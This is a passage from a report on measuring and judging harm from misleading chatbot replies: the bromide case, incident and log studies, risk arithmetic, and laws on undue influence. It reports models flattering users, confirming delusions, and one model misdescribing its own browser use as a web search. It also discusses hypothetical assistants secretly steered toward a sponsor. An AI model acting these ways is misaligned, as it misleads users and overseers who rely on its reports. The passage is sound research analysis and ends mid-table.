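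The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 members of the public worked through medical scenarios online, identifying possible conditions and choosing what to do. The University of Oxford reports that the chatbots in the trial could give inaccurate and inconsistent advice, some of it potentially dangerous. Because these errors were not planted, the trial is closer to ordinary use than one with planted errors, but it is harder to tell how much difference a particular wrong reply made.

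All of these studies end with a decision about a written case or an exam question. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis might lead to the wrong treatment, or a colleague or a blood test might correct it first. The share of wrong answers therefore does not measure how many patients would be harmed.

### The bromide case

A case report covers the rest of the chain, but for only one person. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. Doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

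As he improved, he said he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, sodium chloride, and had decided to cut chloride from his diet. He had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after he left.

There is strong evidence that he took bromide and that it poisoned him. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. His symptoms matched those of bromide poisoning and improved with treatment.

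The first link is much weaker. The doctors never had the conversation log, and they write that they can never know for certain what output he received from ChatGPT. From the dates, they could only narrow the model down to version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This result makes his account more believable, but the doctors think the reply he read was probably about replacing chloride for other purposes, such as cleaning.

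It is also unclear what he would have done without the chatbot's reply. He had studied nutrition, already followed a very restrictive diet, and decided to eliminate chloride before any chatbot suggested a replacement. He might have found bromide on a website, chosen something harmless, or given up the plan. A chat log would show whether he had mentioned his diet, and his browser history might show whether he had looked up bromide before he asked. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the company's services are not for diagnosis or treatment. Those terms are relevant to who is responsible, but not to whether the reply changed what he did.

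A case report can show that a type of harm is possible and describe how it happened in enough detail for doctors to recognise the next case. It can't show how often such harm occurs, because medical journals don't report on people who read the same AI answer and ignored it.

### Harm to people who never used the system

The man with bromide poisoning harmed only himself. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. They contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, where most of the harm fell on the user.

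However, the most common cause of these incidents was malicious use (198 incidents), often by people who made fake voices, images or videos to impersonate, defraud or humiliate someone else. Invented or inaccurate output contributed to only 56 incidents, and it was the cause most often associated with harm to users themselves. The figures therefore don't show that misled users usually harm other people.

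Some incidents did follow that route. In several court cases, lawyers or other users submitted false material that an AI system had generated. Li and colleagues judged that the harm required both the system's false output and the user's failure to check it. The woman who passes the chatbot's answer on to her brother is in a similar position, although she has less reason to know that she should check it.

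The dataset is limited evidence of harm. When a report did not establish whether anyone was hurt, the coders assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, and the coders treated the decision as wrong because nobody could tell whether it was right. Journalists may also over-report dramatic events such as deepfakes, and harms that build up gradually rarely appear as incidents. Only nine of the 499 incidents involved physical harm, but this may reflect which incidents reach the databases more than how often people are injured. Li and colleagues state that their data can't generally establish causes.

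### Calculating whether the advice made the difference

When group data exist, the arithmetic that put the chance at 75% for a convinced reader also works for actions, and it gives a rough answer to the question that the bromide report could not settle. Suppose researchers randomly assign people with back pain to two groups of 1,000. One group reads a chatbot's false reply that two medicines are safe together, and the other reads nothing. (The numbers here are invented, and no ethics committee would allow the study.) In the first group, 12% take both medicines, compared with 4% in the second.

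Dividing the first rate by the second gives a relative risk (*RR*) of 3. Of the 120 people who took both after reading the reply, about 40 would have done so anyway, so the reply accounts for the other 80. The excess share is 80/120, or about 67%. In general, it is (*RR* − 1)/*RR*.

| Took both, with the false reply | Took both, without it | Relative risk | Extra people per 1,000 | Excess share |
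|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4% | 3 | 80 | 67% |
| 7% | 4% | 1.75 | 30 | 43% |

If we know only that a woman read the reply and took both medicines, the excess share is our best estimate of the probability that she would not have taken both without it. The reply more likely than not made the difference if the rates are 12% with it and 4% without it, but probably did not if they are 7% and 4%, even though it still led 30 people in every 1,000 to take a dangerous combination. The probability exceeds 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. In a lawsuit over medical advice, a court may ask whether the advice was more likely than not a cause of the injury. A product can therefore injure many people even if none of them can meet that test using group figures alone.

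The calculation depends on several assumptions, the first being that the two groups are alike apart from the reply they got. In ordinary usage data, people who are keen to take both medicines may phrase their question in a way that makes a reassuring reply more likely. If 8% of those who got the false reply would have taken both anyway, the relative risk is 1.5 and the excess share falls from 67% to 33%.

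It also assumes that the reply never deters anyone from taking both. Suppose that in the 7% example, 10 of the 40 people who would have taken both anyway find the chatbot's breezy answer suspicious, ring a pharmacist and don't take both. Only 30 of the 70 people who took both would then have done so without the reply, so the reply made the difference for the other 40, or 57%. The excess share is therefore a minimum when a reply deters some people and encourages others, and a figure below 50% doesn't prove that the reply probably made no difference.

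Small samples also make the excess share uncertain. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of 3 runs from about 2.1 to 4.2, which keeps the excess share above 50%. With 200 in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.5, and the excess share could be anywhere from 28% to 85%.

The person must also be typical of the group. Individual evidence, such as the transcript and her purchase history, can change the answer completely, so it can outweigh a large trial. Suppose the woman had already put both packets on the kitchen table when she asked. If 30% of people in that position take both after the false reply and 24% do without it, the excess share for them is 20%. If she instead wrote "I won't take the second one unless you tell me it's safe", the probability is far higher than 67%.

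The result also depends on the comparison group. If only 1% of people who read a correct warning would take both, the excess share compared with them is 92%.

In the finance studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 62.3% of people staked money after explicit steering and 52.1% after reading the cards. The relative risk is 1.20 and the excess share about 16%, so most of the people who staked money after steering would probably also have done so after reading the cards. Using the odds ratio of 1.52 in the formula instead of the relative risk would give 34%, twice the correct figure. In the trial of 44 doctors, the top diagnosis was wrong in 23.9% of cases with the flawed recommendations and 9.5% with the error-free ones. That is a relative risk of 2.5 and an excess share of about 60%. Here too, the comparison is with good advice, not with no advice.

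The excess share for an injury can be lower than the share for the action that led to it. Suppose one in ten people who take both medicines has stomach bleeding. Bleeding then occurs in 12 people per 1,000 with the false reply and 4 without it, so the excess share is still 67%. But if another 10 people per 1,000 in each group have stomach bleeding for unrelated reasons, the totals are 22 and 14, and the share falls to 36%. A medical test that identifies the cause, as the bromide level did for the man in the case report, can rule out the unrelated cases and bring the share back to 67%.

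For the woman's brother, the uncertainty builds up over two decisions. Suppose there is a 67% chance that she would not have taken or recommended the medicines without the chatbot's reply, and a 67% chance that he would not have taken them without her recommendation. If the two are independent, the chance that he took them because of the chatbot is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%, which is less likely than not even though each step is more likely than not.

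## Estimating how often this happens among users

The woman and her brother are only two people, but the chatbot may have given the same false reply to thousands of others. Estimating how common such cases are requires counting both the cases and the conversations in which one could have occurred. Audits of answer accuracy don't provide these counts, because auditors choose the questions, and real users may rarely ask them. Usage logs come closest, but the companies that hold them seldom let outsiders read them.

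### Disempowerment patterns in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers worked from summaries. One model discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as routine coding, and another rated the remaining 110,233.

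They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, pulls the person's value judgements away from the values they really hold, or leads them to act against those values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values or did next, so the ratings cover only the *potential* for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic, for example, counts as mild. The approximate rates below combine figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

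| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the model | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

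Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. Where beliefs were at risk, the model had most often validated what the user already thought. It less often gave falsely precise answers about things nobody could know. It rarely made up facts, so searching the logs for invented facts would miss most of these cases. In some of the severe cases, Claude answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user treated each reply as further proof.

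Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that conversations had actually affected what users believed or did. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, which is about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. In another 0.018%, the user appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who act on a reply often don't come back to report it. But some users may have held the belief before the chat, and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing this part of the method.

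In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. A developer who relies on satisfaction scores to find misled users will miss many of them.

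The rate of moderate or severe potential in this rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether it rose because of a change in the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves a rating.

### Figures from other logs

Sycophancy is a milder problem but much more common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, with higher rates in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Across the full sample, which also included conversations that weren't about personal guidance, roughly 1 in 190 contained sycophantic guidance. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts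 whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom users would have asked instead.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, as Sharma and colleagues report, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. These figures describe the users' condition, and many of these users might have been just as unwell without a chatbot. OpenAI also reports that an update cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate of such replies in ordinary use before or after the update. These figures are not enough to work out how many people received a reply that endorsed a delusion.

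OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate such rates before it releases a model. It takes recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies show any of 20 undesired behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that in a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

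Some prediction errors were much larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a model that used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search, which is a false report about its own work. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Their data also exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models.

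Outside researchers can try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat data predicted real rates to within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours they link to AI agents, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and misrepresented work. The public data are therefore least reliable for the false and misleading output that this report is about.

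### How a small error rate can swamp the count

If a harmful pattern occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and users have 100 million conversations a day, it occurs in 10,000 conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues do the same calculation with their own rate and estimate that about 76,000 conversations a day have severe potential to distort beliefs.

To find the 10,000 cases, the developer runs a classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of all other conversations.

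| | Conversations a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the pattern | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Without the pattern | 99,990,000 | 99,990 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 107,990 |

Only 7.4% of the flags are correct, and a developer who counted every flag as a case would overstate the problem almost elevenfold. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own estimates and compares them to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

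The developer could subtract the expected false flags, but the result is accurate only if it knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the true rate is 0.1% and its tests put it at 0.09%, the corrected estimate is about 22,500 cases a day, more than twice the true number. If they put it at 0.11%, the estimate falls below zero.

Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations is safer. If 74 out of 1,000 are real cases, then about 8,000 of all the flagged conversations are real. Estimating how many cases the classifier missed is harder, because the other 2,000 are scattered among nearly 100 million unflagged conversations, or about 1 in 50,000.

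This problem also affects the Claude study. Sharma and colleagues checked their rating model against a person's ratings of 50 conversations, 350 ratings in all. The severity ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This suggests the model applied the scale broadly as the person did, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a small false-positive rate.

The study found about 1,140 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. If the model had wrongly given that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 1,100 of those would be mistakes. The summaries describe many blatant cases, so the true error rate may be much lower, but the check can't rule out a rate of 1%. There were errors in the other direction too. In a test, the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe. The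 researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose a woman has one conversation a day, each with an independent 1-in-1,300 chance of severe potential to distort her beliefs. Over a year, she has about a 24% chance of at least one such conversation. In practice, the cases probably cluster among vulnerable people who return to the same subject, so fewer people would be affected, but each would be affected many times. Sharma and colleagues analysed every conversation in isolation, so their data can't show whether cases cluster in this way.

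### Incident databases and surveys

A case enters an incident database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and reports it. The woman in the medicines case, for example, might blame an upset stomach on her dinner. Bengio and colleagues write that most evidence of harm from AI-generated fake content comes from such databases, and that victims of AI-driven fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment. Someone who took a chatbot's word over a pharmacist's might also keep quiet. Collections such as the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues examined can therefore show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often. A rise in reports could reflect more harm, more users or more press coverage.

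Doctors' records can reveal cases that never reach the news. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. But a doctor can record this only if the chatbot comes up in conversation, and psychiatric patients are not typical of chatbot users.

Surveys can reach people who never complained to anyone, and they measure exposure well. Moore and colleagues cite nationally representative surveys in which 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health and 16% for companionship.

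Surveys are a poor way to measure deception, because a person who still believes a falsehood will say that no chatbot has misled them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,506 people in which biased AI writing suggestions shifted opinions by 13 percentage points, but fewer than 30% of participants noticed the bias. If people notice as rarely in everyday life, a survey would miss more than 70% of such cases. It would also count some people who wrongly think a correct answer misled them.

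Online complaints have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, by a keyword count, about 2.56% of users' discussion of ChatGPT's sycophancy concerned delusions. The researchers caution that their counts do not measure true prevalence. The figure is a share of discussion, not of users, and people experiencing a delusion are unlikely to post that a chatbot caused it.

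### How the logs compare with the laboratory

Each source covers different links in the chain from output to harm, and only experiments reliably provide a counterfactual.

| Source | Output | Belief | Action and harm | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Yes | Sometimes, if the user states it | Rarely | Almost never |
| Replayed conversations | One reply at a time | No | No | No |
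| Incident databases | Sometimes, often second-hand | Sometimes | Yes, mainly dramatic cases | Rarely |
| Surveys | Only as people remember it | Only as people report it | Only as people report it | Only as a guess |
| Randomised experiments | Yes | Yes | Mostly small commitments | Yes, for groups |

In both the logs and the experiments, users tend to approve of replies that mislead them, as Cheng and colleagues found with flattery and Costello and colleagues with conspiracy theories. Both also suggest that much of the harm comes from chatbots agreeing with users. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, an impartial chatbot almost never left the user nearly certain of something false, but such cases became more common as the chatbot became more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that most conversations that could distort beliefs escalated as they went on.

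Experiments differ from everyday use mainly in how often people encounter a misleading model. Costello and colleagues assigned one to a whole group of participants, whereas few everyday users encounter a model instructed to mislead them. Reading such a result as a population figure would therefore greatly overstate the effect on users in general.

The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because they cover different groups of people. If 7% of the 76,000 conversations a day moved someone by at least 40 points, as in the first conspiracy experiment, there would be about 5,300 large shifts a day. But the participants in that experiment started out unsure, while many users in the logs arrived with a belief and asked Claude to confirm it. Those users had less room to move, though confirmation might make them harder to correct later.

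The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread, or effective compared with human-made content. When AI companies investigated influence campaigns that used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is AI-generated. The report suggests that persuasion may be harder in real life because reaching an audience often costs more than producing the content, being wrong has real consequences, and people hear competing views.

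These reasons apply better to propaganda than to private advice. A popular chatbot already has an audience, and a user who asks it about two medicines may hear no other view before she takes them. The risk to her health gives her a reason to check the answer, but only if she doubts it.

Short experiments may also understate some effects because they can't reproduce prolonged use. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. The researchers selected people who had shown delusional thinking and had no comparison group of unharmed users, so they can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions or how common such cases are.

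Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, argue without new data that effects on trust, reliance and judgement may build up over repeated conversations, and that standard tests rarely measure how an exchange affects the user. The log studies don't measure this build-up either, because Sharma and colleagues rated single conversations and OpenAI's simulations regenerate single replies. If each conversation moved a belief by half a point and the effect didn't fade, 100 conversations could move it by 50 points, but an experiment with a few hundred people would probably not detect the effect of one conversation. To find out whether the effect fades, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and compare them with similar people who used the chatbot less.

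## Judging whether the influence was undue

The woman in the medicines case believed a false reply and acted on it, but that alone does not make the chatbot's influence undue. People influence one another constantly, and much of that influence is legitimate. *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* (Shaheed, 2021) gives the examples of parents who entice their children to eat healthily and companies that advertise their products.

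Whether the influence was undue depends on how it worked rather than how far her belief moved, since an accurate leaflet could have moved it just as far. A useful first check is to ask how she would react if she found out how the answer was produced. She would reject the answer if she learned that the chatbot had misread a web page, but if a seller had scripted it, she would have reason to distrust the whole conversation, because the seller had chosen the conclusion before she asked.

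### What consent has to cover

Someone who opens a chatbot consents to use it. If she asks it a question, she also consents to receive advice, and accepts that the advice may change her mind and sometimes be wrong. She has not consented to being steered toward a conclusion that somebody else picked in advance. Similarly, a patient who asks a doctor for a prescription has not agreed to take whichever drug earns the doctor a commission.

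People can consent to steering. A smoker may install an app designed to persuade him to quit. He knows which way it will push him, he shares the aim, and he can delete the app. But his consent would not cover secret instructions for the app to recommend a sponsor's nicotine gum. Shaheed asks whether consent was free and informed, and whether the person had the capacity to give it. For steering, "informed" should mean at least that the person knows which way the system is steering them and who benefits.

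Terms of service rarely meet that standard. Suppose a user clicked "accept" a year ago on terms that included the clause "responses may reflect commercial partnerships". He can't tell from that clause which replies a sponsor has influenced, or in whose favour, and he could refuse it only by giving up the service. Although his click is evidence that he agreed to use the product, it is weak evidence that he agreed to the steering.

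A warning that the model can make mistakes is weaker still, because steering is a different risk. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two insurance policies, each of which is better for half of its users. An honest assistant picks the better policy 90% of the time, so a user who heeds the warning can reasonably treat its advice as 90% reliable. A steered assistant that always names the sponsor's policy is right for only 50% of users, so following its advice is no better than picking at random, yet it carries the same warning. Asking again may expose an honest mistake, but the steered assistant will repeat its answer.

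A clear label next to the recommendation would be much better evidence of consent, and so could make the influence more legitimate, but it may not weaken it. In *Just the Facts*, revealing the AI's aim in advance made little difference. Even full consent may not be a legal defence, because according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the EU's AI Act, consent does not make a prohibited practice lawful. A user also cannot consent for other people, such as the brother in the medicines case.

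### The UN factors for manipulation of thought

Freedom of thought has absolute protection in international human rights law. States may sometimes limit how people express their beliefs, but they may never interfere with thought itself. Shaheed, who was then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, made the first attempt within the UN system to set out in full what this right covers. He reports growing support among legal scholars for the view that it includes freedom from manipulation, and suggests four factors for judging individual cases:

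- *Consent.* Did the person agree to the practice, explicitly or tacitly, and was that consent free and informed?
- *Concealment.* Would a reasonable person be aware of the intended influence, for example because an advert carries a label?
- *Asymmetrical power.* Does the influencer have more power than the person, and use it to promote one narrative to the exclusion of others? Can the person readily change or appeal against this?
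- *Harm.* Did the influencer intend harm or cause it?

Commentators disagree about the last factor, harm. Some use it to tell manipulation from permissible influence, while others hold that it only makes manipulation worse. Suppose a health app invents frightening stories to get a man to take the blood pressure tablets he needs. On the first view, the app may have done nothing impermissible, because he benefits. On the second, it may still have violated his freedom of thought by undermining his ability to decide rationally.

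The list is open-ended, and the weight of each factor depends on the case. Shaheed suggests that power imbalances might matter most when a company filters what children see online, whereas a parent's influence might be impermissible only if it causes harm.

This flexibility leaves the boundary of the right unclear, which could discourage legitimate speech, because an absolute right would always override another person's freedom of expression (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023, *The right to freedom of thought*). The same paper notes that a violation may impair the victim's ability to report it. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the European human rights body ODIHR, collects further criteria from academic work, including the severity of the mental effects and how much control the person keeps over their thoughts afterwards.

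The right has had little practical effect so far. *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity* (Yildirim-Vranckaert, 2024) concludes that it covers manipulation in theory but remains too abstract and ambiguous to work well against it. For now, the four factors are more useful as questions for an investigator than as grounds for a lawsuit.

### Undue influence in contracts, gifts and wills

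English courts can set aside a contract or gift that one person obtained through undue influence over another. The leading modern authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion had the support of all five judges, explained that courts look at how a person formed the intention to enter a transaction. Influence is undue when it would be unfair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of the person's free will.

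The influence may take the form of open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. It may also come from a relationship in which one person trusts another, who takes unfair advantage of that trust. The second kind can leave no evidence of any particular act of persuasion, so the courts let the claimant prove it indirectly, from two facts:

1. The claimant placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over the claimant.
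2. The transaction calls for explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.

If the claimant proves both, the other side has to produce evidence that it did not abuse its influence. Lord Nicholls thought the second requirement was common sense, since it would be absurd to presume that every child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence. The worse the transaction is for the claimant, the stronger the explanation must be. But disadvantage is not an essential element, so the claimant need not have lost anything.

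In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or medical adviser and patient, the law conclusively presumes that one party had influence over the other. Whether a medical chatbot could count as a medical adviser is an open question. In other relationships, courts ask how much trust the person actually placed in the other party. Someone who asks a chatbot about one air fare has probably not trusted its operator enough to establish influence, but someone who has let it manage his savings for a year might have.

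Independent advice is evidence that a person decided freely, but it is not conclusive. As Lord Nicholls observed, someone can fully understand a large gift and still make it under another person's influence. An assistant that steers a man towards an expensive fund may therefore exert undue influence even if it states the fees correctly. A second opinion from another chatbot running on the same model would hardly count as independent advice.

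The company that operates a chatbot may not be the one that sells the product. Traditionally, a buyer wronged by a third party could escape the contract only if the seller knew about the wrong. The House of Lords went further to protect wives who guarantee their husbands' debts, by requiring banks to take reasonable steps to ensure that the wife understands the risk. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) follows the later cases up to a UK Supreme Court decision in June 2025. If a sponsor has paid for secret steering, the buyer could escape the contract even under the traditional rule, because the sponsor knows what the chatbot is doing.

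The rule for wills is much narrower. English courts do not presume undue influence from a relationship of trust, and anyone who contests a will on this ground has to prove coercion. Suppose a companion app flatters a lonely man for months until he wills his house to its developer. The will might well stand, although a court could set aside the same gift if he had made it during his lifetime.

### The EU's consumer law

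The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers how traders promote, sell or supply products to consumers. It defines undue influence as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The consolidated text of September 2026 keeps the term (European Union, 2026).

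A practice that involves undue influence is unlawful if it also significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to, and leads or is likely to lead to a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include buying, paying for or keeping a product. Authorities consider the timing and persistence of the practice, any barriers to cancelling, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A companion app that begs a grieving subscriber not to cancel could meet these conditions.

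A hidden commission would not count as undue influence under the Directive, because it puts no pressure on anyone. The Directive deals with concealment separately, as a misleading omission, which includes failing to identify a commercial intent that isn't apparent from the context. A false statement about a product can be a misleading action, and so can an accurate one if its overall presentation deceives. A practice can therefore be unlawful even if it involves no undue influence.

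The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour of only a group that is vulnerable through age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, the test is its effect on an average member of that group. Courts and authorities can order a trader to stop without proof of loss, intention or negligence. But the Directive might not cover the chatbot's reply to the woman's question about her medicines unless the reply was directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product.

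### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, gives 2 February 2025 as the date from which the bans in Article 5 apply. Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful manipulation and has four conditions, all of which must hold:

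1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and so causing them to take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

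The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret "purposefully" to include systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word seems to require a human purpose. For example, a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers approve of answers that use them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without an intention to manipulate.

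The Commission is more lenient when a system produces false information incidentally. Such a system may not count as using deceptive techniques, particularly if its provider has told users about its limitations and built in appropriate safeguards. This leniency applies only if the provider doesn't intend the system for sensitive areas such as health, education and elections, and nobody deploys it there. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about medicines is a hard case, because its provider may say that it isn't a medical product while knowing that people use it as one.

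An effect on decision-making counts as material distortion only if it is substantial, but authorities need not prove that it has already occurred. They normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group. If that doesn't work, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider the effect on a specific individual.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as severity, duration, reversibility and the victim's vulnerability. The number of people affected also matters, but the Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant. If an assistant steers a million people into each paying £5 too much, they lose £5 million in total, but the effect on each person is probably not significant enough.

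The Commission's example of a banned system is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water, which causes a user to have a heart attack. The provider did not intend this, but it could reasonably have expected some users to follow the advice, and it did not take adequate precautions. The ban would not cover harm caused by events in a user's life that the provider could not have foreseen.

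Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a manipulative or deceptive technique. A serious mental illness could qualify as a disability, but loneliness is harder to fit into any of the three categories.

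### Whether manipulation requires intent

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can manipulate a person without meaning to lead her astray. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. A manipulator tries to move another person's levers away from the settings that the manipulator considers ideal. On this account, someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood does not manipulate anyone, because he is trying to give the other person a belief he thinks is true.

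Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat concealment as central to manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They hold that manipulators intentionally and covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how people make them.

In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator aims to have some effect on a person and does not care whether the method reveals reasons to that person. On this account, manipulation requires neither concealment nor a wish to mislead. A salesman who makes whatever claims sell, true or false, is manipulating his customers even when he tells the truth. Klenk's view resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's description of bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

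None of these accounts makes a plain error manipulative. A chatbot that misreads a web page about two medicines is not trying to change how anyone thinks or feels, or to hide anything. It may be indifferent to the truth, because it arguably cares about nothing, but Klenk also requires an aim to influence the person, which the chatbot lacks when it simply makes an error.

The accounts differ on whether there is manipulation when a model learns to agree with users because users rated agreeable replies higher. If nobody at the company wanted users to believe falsehoods, there is no manipulation in Noggle's sense. Users can't see how the training shaped the replies, but Susser and colleagues would probably still find no manipulation unless the company knew about the problem and exploited it. On Klenk's account, the company could count as manipulative if it wanted people to like the product and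 keep using it, and did not care whether the replies gave them good reasons for what they came to believe.

Klenk's account may cover too much, since a soothing voice or a catchy tune also influences people without revealing reasons. But if manipulation required intent, a company could avoid the charge by never investigating how its model wins approval. That problem is more serious for AI, where training can produce a manipulative technique that nobody designed. A reasonable working rule is that influence can be undue without intent, but not through error alone. Someone must have designed or trained the system to produce an effect on the user, without adequate concern for whether its replies were true, and the user must not have agreed to this.

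By this rule, the chatbot's honest mistake about the medicines was misleading but not undue. If the chatbot called them safe only because the woman had said she thought so, the influence may well have been undue, depending on what the developer knew about its sycophancy and did to reduce it.

### Three cases under the four tests

In the first of three invented cases, an airline's chatbot tells a bereaved passenger that he can claim a discount after his flight, when he can only do so beforehand. The airline had tested the chatbot, and nobody intended the error. (A similar mistake led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about compensation.)

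In the second, a retired man has relied on a financial assistant to manage his savings for a year. Its operator has secretly instructed it to favour a sponsor's fund, and he moves £40,000 there on its advice, without consulting anyone else. The fund charges 2% a year, compared with 0.5% for an equivalent one. If both earn 5% a year before fees, he will have about £24,000 less after 20 years.

In the third case, a woman with a psychotic illness tells a companion app about her diagnosis and says that her neighbours are spying on her. The developer trained the app on users' approval ratings. The app agrees with her for weeks, and she stops taking her medication.

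The table applies each test as if it covered all three countries and products.

| Test | Airline's honest error | Secretly steered assistant | Companion that confirms a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
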